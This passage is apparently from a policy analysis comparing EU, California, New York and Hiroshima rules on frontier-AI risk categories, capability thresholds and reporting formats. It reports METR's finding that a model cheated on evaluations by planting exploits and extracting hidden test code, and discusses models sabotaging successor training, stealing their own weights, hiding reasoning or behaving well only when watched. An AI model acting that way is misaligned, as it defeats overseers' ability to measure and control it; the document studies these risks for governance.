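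A union of five headings is hardly longer, but it has no natural end because Europe's search is open-ended. If a taxonomy added every example in the Code, it would have well over a dozen entries, and a team with limited time might spend it on the ones that are easiest to test. A wider union can also include categories that other countries would not want. *AIR 2024* notes that some categories in Chinese policies, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship when regulators enforce them. A developer that adopted them could cover more of the taxonomy without making anyone safer.

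A better list would still include every regime's risks but would separate each danger from its legal conditions. A single entry for cyberattacks could record whether a human was supervising, how large the possible harm is, whether that harm would come from one incident and whether the information was already public. The developer would describe the danger once, then apply each regime's rule to see which cases it covers. This takes more work than a list of headings, but the developer would not have to decide whether "cyber" means the same thing in California's rules as in Europe's.

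### Three cases

Suppose testers find that a new model can guide someone with no chemistry training through making a nerve agent. In Europe this falls under the CBRN category, since the model makes a chemical attack much easier. In California and New York it counts as expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and a release in a crowded place could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer would have to assess the risk under all three laws and could use one category for all of them. It would not have to mention the result in a Hiroshima submission.

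The developer could still argue that the information was already public. The state exclusion might apply if the model only repeated a textbook. It would be harder to invoke if the model had combined scattered sources and corrected the user's mistakes, because nothing in substantially similar form would exist elsewhere. The developer also couldn't rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same help, because the exclusion doesn't count other foundation models as a public source. Europe's definition has no such exclusion, but the more a person could already learn from a library, the weaker the claim that the model significantly lowers the barrier.

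Voter manipulation gives a very different result. A campaign might use a model to hold millions of personalised conversations before an election and mislead each voter about the candidates. This is close to the centre of the Code's category of harmful manipulation, which covers personalised targeting of large populations and mentions the danger to democratic processes. The risk is also realistic enough to test for, since Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

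None of the state routes applies. The campaign does not involve making a weapon, people are directing the model, and misleading voters is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. Even if the model had escaped its operators and run the campaign by itself, there would be no mass casualties or billion-dollar loss of property. This seems deliberate, since Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as aimed at catastrophic risk rather than more immediate concerns such as misinformation.

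Different publication rules widen this gap. The developer would report its manipulation tests to the AI Office but might not have to publish even a summary, and the state transparency reports need only cover catastrophic risk. A company could therefore discover that its model was very good at misleading voters, comply with all three laws and tell the public nothing. It could mention the finding in a Hiroshima submission, but it wouldn't have to.

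Suppose a model working as an autonomous agent steals $2 billion from a financial company, with nobody supervising it. The state laws are more specific here. Theft is on their list, intangible property counts, and the loss is twice the $1 billion threshold. The result would be less clear if a criminal had been directing the model throughout, or if many copies of the model had each stolen a small sum, because a single incident has to meet the threshold. Shareholder losses couldn't make up a shortfall, at least in New York, where a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage.

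In Europe, the answer depends on how the model did it. If it broke into the company's systems through a large and sophisticated attack, the risk is cyber offence. If its operators tried to stop it and couldn't, the risk is loss of control. If it simply sent convincing false invoices while its operators weren't paying attention, neither category clearly fits, and manipulation would be hard to argue unless the model had targeted high-stakes decision-makers. The developer would then have to find the risk through the Code's wider search. The examples there include economic security, and the possible sources of risk include "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties. Two careful developers might disagree about whether the risk was systemic. Under Hiroshima, the company again decides whether to mention the subject.

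A list of only the three shared headings would have covered the nerve agent well, some versions of the theft, and not the voters. A developer using the combined list of five headings would at least examine all three cases.

### What a common list would gain and risk

A common list would mainly help outsiders compare companies. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has already assessed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI against the Code's risk identification measure. Without a shared list, readers have to work out whether one company's "autonomy" is another's "loss of control", and they can easily mistake a missing category for one with an unfamiliar name. A common list would also save some relabelling. The nerve agent test could have the same heading in every document, though the documents would still differ.

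The objection is that a danger missing from the common list might go unexamined everywhere. Developers would use the list to plan their tests, outside evaluators would build tests for its categories, and regulators would check that each heading had an entry. All of them could do this conscientiously without noticing the omission. The risk is real because lists of AI dangers have changed quickly. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 was the first of the state bills it examined to include loss of control, and New York added it only in the final amendment to RAISE. If the states had settled on a common list in 2024, it might well have left out loss of control, which all three laws now cover.

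A list can also omit a risk for reasons unrelated to its importance. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of their report to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and complement other assessments. That is sensible for a scientific report, but a developer that used the table of contents as its checklist would stop looking at privacy, which the Code still gives as an example of something to consider.

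A danger missing from either California's or New York's definition is almost certainly missing from the other, so merging those two lists would lose little protection. The difference between the American and European lists matters more, because only the European list creates a legal duty to examine manipulation. A common list would keep manipulation only if it included every risk from each list, rather than just the risks they share.

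A fixed list cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of yet, so a common list also needs something like the Code's open-ended search. METR's template includes one alongside its four main categories. The search depends on the developer's judgement, and a company in a hurry could easily conclude that it had found nothing new, but somebody still has to look. Of the four regimes, only the EU's requires such a search, and only for models on the European market.

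## Can one capability threshold serve all four regimes?

Once a developer knows which dangers to look for, it must decide how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards. This capability threshold matters legally only if the model or its developer has already passed a coverage threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. A shared capability threshold is therefore of limited use to a company that is not legally required to set one.

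### Three models

Suppose three companies each release a new general-purpose model in Europe, California and New York, and none of them has trained a larger one.

| | 5×10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue | 2×10^26 FLOP, $300 million revenue | 2×10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California and New York | None | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Those two plus a framework, risk summaries and quarterly summaries; registration in New York |
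| Hiroshima | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Where it must define capability thresholds | EU, if it follows the Code | EU, if it follows the Code | EU, if it follows the Code, and both states |

The $2 billion company earns four times the states' revenue threshold, but the state laws don't yet apply to it because its model was trained with too little compute. They could apply later, because they count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good results) along with the original run. Another 6×10^25 FLOP of either would bring the total to 1.1×10^26.

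The $300 million company has trained a model large enough to count under both states' laws, but its revenue is too low for it to need a safety framework, so it needs no capability thresholds either. If the $10 billion company bought it, it would count as a large developer and need both, because a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates.

The table's answers for Europe are less final than they appear. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, only presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but it must prove this, and the duties apply if the Commission isn't persuaded.

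The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data among the criteria, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users and the model's access to tools. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. Neither state gives its regulators a comparable power over individual models.

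### What the laws say about capability thresholds

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (quoted from AGORA's copy). These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but the statute does not say where to set them or how to measure them. The New York State Assembly's version of the RAISE amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats this clause word for word, under a requirement to describe each subject "in detail".

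The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific. Measure 4.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires signatories to set risk tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must set such tiers for all four specified risks, but can use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit those risks.

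The framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached. That estimate can be a range or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. When the company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities, those abilities improve later, or the safeguards fail. It can proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. CSET points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

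A threshold that meets the Code's requirements should therefore fit into a Californian or New York framework too, as long as the developer also considers the states' own list of dangers. A threshold written for either state is less likely to meet the Code's requirements. A statement that the company will act when a model becomes "highly capable" in biology might be enough to describe its approach in California, but nobody could measure whether a model had reached that point.

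A company might not want to use the Code's version of the threshold everywhere, because state law makes its published framework binding, whereas the European framework goes to the AI Office and may stay largely confidential. The company's lawyers could put a precise threshold in the European document and a looser one on the website. The state texts don't appear to forbid this unless the public version is materially misleading. The company would then use one threshold internally, but outsiders couldn't hold it to the precise version.

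Hiroshima requires no capability thresholds. A developer could describe the ones it uses in its answers.

### The parts of a reusable threshold

Two companies can apply a threshold in the same way only if it has six parts: a threat scenario, the ability that matters in that scenario, a test of that ability, a score, the conditions of testing, and the response when a model reaches the score. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a sample cyber tier with most of these parts.

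| Part | METR's sample cyber tier, August 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A model carries out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for no more than human experts would cost |
| Ability | Solving difficult hacking problems autonomously |
| Test | Offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours |
| Score | 50% reliability |
| Conditions | An "elicited" model |
| Response | Before development, security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the model; before outside release, identity checks on users of its advanced cyber abilities |

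The entry for conditions is the least detailed. *Elicitation* means giving a model the prompts, tools and attempts it needs to show its full ability, and a tester can do a lot of it or very little. Suppose a model solves a challenge on 30% of its attempts. With one try, it falls well short of the 50% score. With two independent tries and only one success needed, its chance is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and it passes. Two companies could adopt METR's wording in full and reach opposite results about the same model because one allowed a second attempt.

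METR warns that its descriptions of tiers do not always explain how to measure them and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

The threat scenario also determines which laws the threshold suits. METR's sample tier suits the state laws, which count only unsupervised cyberattacks, but a European developer would need another tier for the help that a model gives human attackers, which researchers call *uplift*. METR suggests in its template looking at existing work for that second tier. A shared cyber threshold would then consist of two thresholds, one for autonomous attacks and one for uplift, and the first could be used under both the state and European laws.

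### How similar are developers' thresholds already?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. Nine use capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Far fewer cover manipulation. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not list it among their main threats, although both signed the Code, which requires tiers for it.

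The biological thresholds are the best candidates for a common one, because most of these companies have one and the wording is often close.

| Developer and level | Who gets help | With what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining a CBRN weapon, and deploying it | Not stated in the definition |
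| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios, with additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people for a known threat, or experts for a new one | Developing and delivering a CBRN weapon | Not stated, but repeating public information counts only as Low |

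These definitions are all meant to describe a model that makes weapons accessible to people who could not otherwise build them, but they could classify the same model differently. A model that helps a biology graduate make a pathogen but not spread it meets OpenAI's description and probably not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. California's and New York's definitions cover help with either "creation or release", and the Code's covers everything from design to use. A common threshold for the three laws would therefore have to treat help with any one stage as sufficient.

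Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, fits the states' exclusion of public information fairly well, because the exclusion doesn't count other foundation models as a public source. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021, so a model that repeats something first published in 2024 might count as giving new help under OpenAI's policy but not under state law. A single test could cover both baselines by giving one comparison group the internet of 2021 and another today's internet without chatbots, but it would cost more than testing against one baseline.

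Similar wording can also hide how little a company has committed to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

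Those scores depend partly on the benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also grade written commitments, not what companies do in practice. Still, some of the improvement would not require new science. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54% overall, compared with a median of 18% and a top score of 34%, for Anthropic.

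### Should the threshold measure capability or risk?

Some researchers think a common standard should consider more than capability. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It proposes tiers based on expected harm, meaning the likelihood and severity of a harm. For instance, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

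Caputo and colleagues argue that a capability test gives only a lower bound, since a model may be able to do more than the testers managed to show. The test can also miss a model that fails it but is very good at a related task. And it leaves out conditions outside the model that affect the risk. The same hacking ability is more dangerous if many criminals can use it and hospitals have weak defences. Government institutes may know more about those conditions than the developer does, so they want the institutes to supply that information.

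Under their proposal, developers should estimate the probability and size of the harm where possible, and cybersecurity is a promising place to start because organisations already record many attacks. Where the numbers would be too uncertain, developers should use detailed scenarios, or capability alone if those don't work either.

Under the Code, tiers for the four specified risks may include risk estimates but must also refer to capabilities, so a tier defined only as "a 5% chance of serious harm" would not qualify. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* nonetheless describes the Code as an advance on common practice, because companies have typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. The state laws call for thresholds about capabilities but don't otherwise specify them.

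Capability is probably a better main basis than expected harm for a threshold meant to work in several places. A model can have the same capability score in Brussels and Sacramento, but its expected harm also depends on who uses it, which safeguards are on and how well local targets defend themselves. Each developer can add a risk estimate for regulators who want one. This approach does not settle how much danger is too much, which Caputo and colleagues call a political question that companies are answering for themselves.

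### Why the scoring rule has to be shared too

Even a precise numerical threshold can give different results depending on how evaluators score a model. The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR counted cheating (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating success to length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden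 tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Suppose developers had agreed to strengthen their safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, about one working week. No regime has such a threshold, but the example shows the effect of the scoring rule.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Against a 40-hour line |
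|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

The model, the tasks and the attempts are the same in every row. METR considers none of the figures robust, so they do not show which side of the threshold GPT-5.6 Sol is on. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The figure above 270 hours is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

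The differences would matter when comparing companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If OpenAI counted cheating as failure and a competitor counted it as success, their published horizons would not be comparable, despite having the same name and unit.

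Whether a test counts cheating as failure should depend on the threat scenario. Counting it as failure makes sense if the worry is that a model could take over AI research, because a model that gets the answer to a research problem by cheating has not shown that it can do research. It makes less sense if the worry is cyberattacks, because finding an unintended way into hidden files is close to the ability in question. A threshold used for both scenarios may therefore need two scoring rules. Testers also have to write the instructions carefully, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

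A shared threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. If the developer compares the bottom of the interval with the 40-hour line, the model is below the line whether METR counts the cheating as failure or leaves it out. If the developer uses the top, the model is just at the line when the cheating counts as failure and far beyond it when the cheating is left out. The Code's safety margin favours the top, the more cautious choice, but the Code does not specify a number. It requires the model report to explain how the developer scored its evaluations, but the state laws require only summaries of assessments and results, so a state filing could omit the scoring rule.

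METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That seems a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but another evaluator could weigh the same evidence differently. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

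Developers could agree in advance what to do when a test gives no clear answer. The most cautious rule would treat the threshold as reached if any plausible scoring method puts the model above it. In this example, this rule would trigger the safeguards for a model that METR did not consider significantly beyond the state of the art. A milder rule would require a second kind of evidence before release. Either would be better than letting the developer choose a scoring method after seeing the results.

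### Is compute a good enough substitute?

Training compute is easier to measure than capability, because developers can calculate it from their own records, but a more capable model does not always use more of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally less capable model. A legal threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model uses while answering, which can improve its results considerably. The Code treats an increase in that computing as a possible reason to update a model report, but the states do not count it towards their 10^26 FLOP threshold.

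The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have a different complaint, that the threshold will cover too many models. They wrote the chapter assuming that between 5 and 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the Code, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Many of those would not be among the most advanced, so the AI Office could spend much of its time on models that the rules were not meant to cover. The drafters want the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest it, and explore thresholds that take capability into account.

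Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. California's criteria for revising its definitions help explain why legislators like it. The state's technology department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A capability test does badly on the first criterion because there is no model to test before training, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how it could also do badly on simplicity. Compute does better on both, but outsiders often have to estimate it, as Epoch did.

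The defence works better for Europe than for the two states. A filter will make mistakes in both directions, and the Commission can correct them by exempting a weak model above the threshold or designating a strong one below it. The Commission can also move the threshold, which was still at 10^25 FLOP in the July 2026 text. In California and New York, a model below 10^26 FLOP gets no closer look however capable it is, unless the legislature changes the law. California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

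Compute can also help developers decide when to test. METR's template calls for lighter tests at each doubling of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms don't change, effective compute doubles twice between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. A company following this schedule could find that its model had crossed a biological threshold at 5×10^25 FLOP, when the European duties already applied and the American ones did not.

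## Can one report format serve several regulators?

After testing a model against its thresholds, a developer has to write up the results for each regime. Researchers have published two formats that could make these write-ups more alike. One is a guide, written for California, New York and the EU together, to reporting the risks of models that a company uses internally. The other, STREAM, is a checklist for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, and was not designed around any one law.

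### Models used inside the company

Developers usually use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Outsiders can do little to examine a model during this period, even though it may have access to the company's training systems, security controls and private code.

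*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a "harmonized standard" for reporting these risks under the two state laws and the EU's Code of Practice. The guide is not a harmonised standard in the EU's legal sense. It covers unreleased models, as well as released models that staff use with extra abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

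The guide sorts evidence into a grid, with two ways harm could start as the rows and means, motive and opportunity as the columns. In *autonomous AI misbehaviour*, a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative, such as sabotaging the training of its successor. In an *insider threat*, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with a model.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
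| AI misbehaviour | Scores on difficult benchmarks; how much of the company's AI research the model does; whether it can hide its reasoning | How it behaves when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour in everyday use | What it can access and change; how well the company monitors it |
| Insider threats | How much more help it gives with weapons than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Who has access; how the company prevents and detects misuse |

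Either row can lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, to direct misuse such as weapons development, or to theft of the model's weights. The guide leaves out honest failures, such as a model writing faulty code because a task was too hard for it. The EU's definition of chemical and biological risk includes accidents, so a European report may need to cover accidents that the grid has no place for.

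From this evidence the developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe to use internally. Delaney and colleagues want separate arguments for the two rows, each using evidence from all three columns, because every kind of argument has a weakness. An argument from means ("the model isn't able to do this") will stop working as models improve. An argument from opportunity depends on controls that may have undiscovered flaws, so the developer has to keep testing its defences by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, when a model may have both the ability and the access to do serious harm. But motive is very hard to measure, since models sometimes behave well only because they are being tested, so arguments from motive have some of the weakest evidence today.

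### When a report is due

A developer following the guide asks three questions about an internal model. The first is whether the model is in scope, meaning it is riskier than anything the developer has released to the public. A model could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained in a new way that makes it harder to rule out *misalignment*, the pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Fixing a bug or adding one new tool is not enough to bring a model into scope.

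If the model is in scope, the developer checks whether its last safety case is still valid. It should send the regulator an update within 14 days if it has never written a safety case, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has grown, or if there has been a significant incident that the developer did not foresee. The update covers everything if the old argument has largely failed, and only the changed factors if part of it still holds.

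Otherwise, if three months have passed since its last report, the developer sends a quarterly report, which can repeat most of the previous one. The quarterly report is meant to cover small changes that add up, because internal models go through many short-lived variants with no clear release date.

Suppose a company's internal coding model is already in scope, and the company starts letting it change training software without human review. The model's means are the same because it is no more capable than before, but it has more opportunity to do harm, so the company should send a targeted update within 14 days. If the company had only given the model a better calculator, it could mention the change in its next quarterly report.

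Under the guide, a developer should also present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. It should explain why it left out any of the listed kinds of evidence, so that a regulator can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. Full test methods go in a technical annex. The insider-threat material goes to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because a description of how a company vets and monitors its staff could help a malicious employee. The AI misbehaviour section is more suitable for a public summary, although Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving model might be able to read the summary too.

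### How well does the guide fit the three laws?

The two states are the easiest to serve with one report, because their texts on internal use are nearly identical. Besides the regular summaries, both require a large developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight. A quarterly report that follows the guide would fit both states.

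It would also contain a lot that neither state requires. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires only "a summary of any assessment". That is much less than a safety case, and the law has no direct equivalent of the 14-day updates or the insider-threat annex. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several respects. Many of these come from risk reports that Anthropic already publishes, but the insider-threat section goes beyond current industry practice.

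A company might hesitate to adopt the extra parts. If it wrote the 14-day deadline into its published framework, it would be legally bound by a deadline that the legislature never set. A longer report also contains more statements that could turn out to be wrong, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect a company that honestly sets out the case against its own conclusions.

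Scope is a bigger problem, because the guide defines it by relative risk and the states define it by compute. Suppose a large developer trains an internal model with 2×10^26 FLOP that turns out weaker and no riskier than the one it already sells. The guide's opening question puts the model out of scope, but in California it is still a frontier model. In a footnote, Delaney and colleagues recommend at least a brief report on any model above the compute threshold, but a company that followed the flowchart and skipped the footnote would omit this one. Conversely, an internal model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP would be in the guide's scope if it reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it is too small for either state law. A company that followed only the statutes would therefore omit it.

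The law is even less certain in Europe. Whether the AI Act covers internal use at all "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in May 2026. The arguments for coverage rely on the Act's references to companies that put AI systems "into service" and to AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The arguments against rely mainly on two exceptions, one for systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A company that uses an unreleased model only to help design its successor can reasonably claim to be doing research. If the company's legal and HR departments also use the model, it is harder to argue that research is the "sole purpose".

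The Code of Practice gives the guide more support than the Act does. It defines "use" to include a signatory's own use of its model, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and requires protection against insiders, including models that try to steal their own weights. A signatory's model report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But if the company never puts the model on the EU market, it may never have to give the AI Office a model report. In Europe, the guide is therefore more useful as a source of material for the model report than as a quarterly filing.

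The confidential annex also matters less in California. The digest of the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* describes a confidential channel for internal-use summaries and an exemption for them from the state's public records law. The whole report, not just the annex, could therefore stay confidential. Separating public from private material becomes important if a company chooses to publish a summary.

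The guide does not cover the Hiroshima Process, under which a company could at most describe its internal safeguards in general terms. Its claim to fit three regimes is well supported for California and New York but only partly supported for the EU.

### Riskier than what?

The guide requires a developer to argue that using an internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools, not that the model poses no risk at all. Whether the model is in scope, however, depends on a comparison with the developer's own released models. A company that lags behind its competitors might therefore have to report a new model because it is riskier than the company's own released models, and then argue that the risk is acceptable because a competitor already sells something similar.

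An employee who wants help with a weapon gains little from an internal model that is no more helpful than a public chatbot. Comparing the two models therefore lets the company focus on what internal use changes, such as missing safety filters or wider access, without writing a full safety case for every harmless variant.

Showing that other models already pose the same danger could help a developer's safety case under the guide without removing the risk from its state filing. The state laws' exclusion for public information doesn't extend to other foundation models, so a danger can still count as a catastrophic risk even if every competitor's chatbot poses it too.

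Another problem is that the baseline moves. Suppose each new internal model is 10% riskier than the public models of the time, and the developer considers 10% too little to matter. When the developer releases the model, it becomes part of the next baseline. After seven rounds, the risk is 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95 times what it was at the start, but the developer has never reported a meaningful increase. The 10% is only an example, and the guide sets no figure. Its quarterly reports are meant to catch small changes that accumulate inside the developer, but they would miss this pattern if each one used the latest public models for comparison.

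The comparison is also less informative about sabotage. A public model usually has no access to the developer's training systems, so an internal model that could corrupt them has no obvious public equivalent. Delaney and colleagues sensibly count wider access as an added risk, but this only shows that the risk has gone up. The developer still has to decide whether it is acceptable. Also reporting where the model falls relative to a fixed capability threshold would help with both problems, and a developer that signs the Code already needs such thresholds.

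### What a STREAM report contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem that developers often publish a score on a dangerous-capability test without enough detail for anyone else to interpret it. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues revised the standard after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

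| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards on |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, the uncertainty and the number of runs |
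| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a single test doesn't usually have to meet all 28. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partially meets, and none for the rest. For example, a company that used only part of a test gets half a point for stating how many questions it used. To get the full point, it must also state how long the original test was and how it chose the questions, because it could otherwise have kept only the easy or the hard ones.

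Under STREAM, a developer can leave out details that could help someone build a weapon and still get credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Otherwise, STREAM counts only what is in the report itself. So if a company sends a full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a short one for California, the public report could score badly even though a regulator has all the details.

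A STREAM score measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. Suppose a company gives its model a quiz on textbook facts to check whether the model could help build a biological weapon. The quiz is a poor measure of that ability, but the company could still get full marks by describing it completely and admitting its limitations. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use a STREAM score to decide whether a model is safe. A complete report lets an expert see that a test is bad, but someone still has to read the report and object.

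The first version also covers only benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring. It leaves out *red teaming*, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. This omission matters more for some companies than others. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to subjects such as cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward.

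### What three developers left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, used it to examine reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports from spring 2025 because they were among the most detailed then available. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results show what developers were already reporting, not whether they ignored the standard.

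For most of the tests, two analysts graded each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the grades, voted on the few disagreements that remained and sent their findings to the companies for comment. For Gemini, only one analyst made the initial assessment.

Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only partially, and seven were not met by any report.

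The figure of 16 combines the best reporting from three companies, and the reporting on any single test usually met fewer criteria. OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long biological-risk questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. A company could therefore improve its report a good deal just by including the kinds of information its competitors already publish.

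The information missing from all three reports would be harder to get from a competitor. None gave an example question, described in full how the company had elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the sensitive parts removed.

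Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a missing comparison can hide. It compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers would have seen only that it was somewhat better than the older ones. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Still, a regulator who learned that the model was about as good as an expert would ask quite different questions from one who learned only that it had improved on earlier models.

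### How one virology test gave two answers

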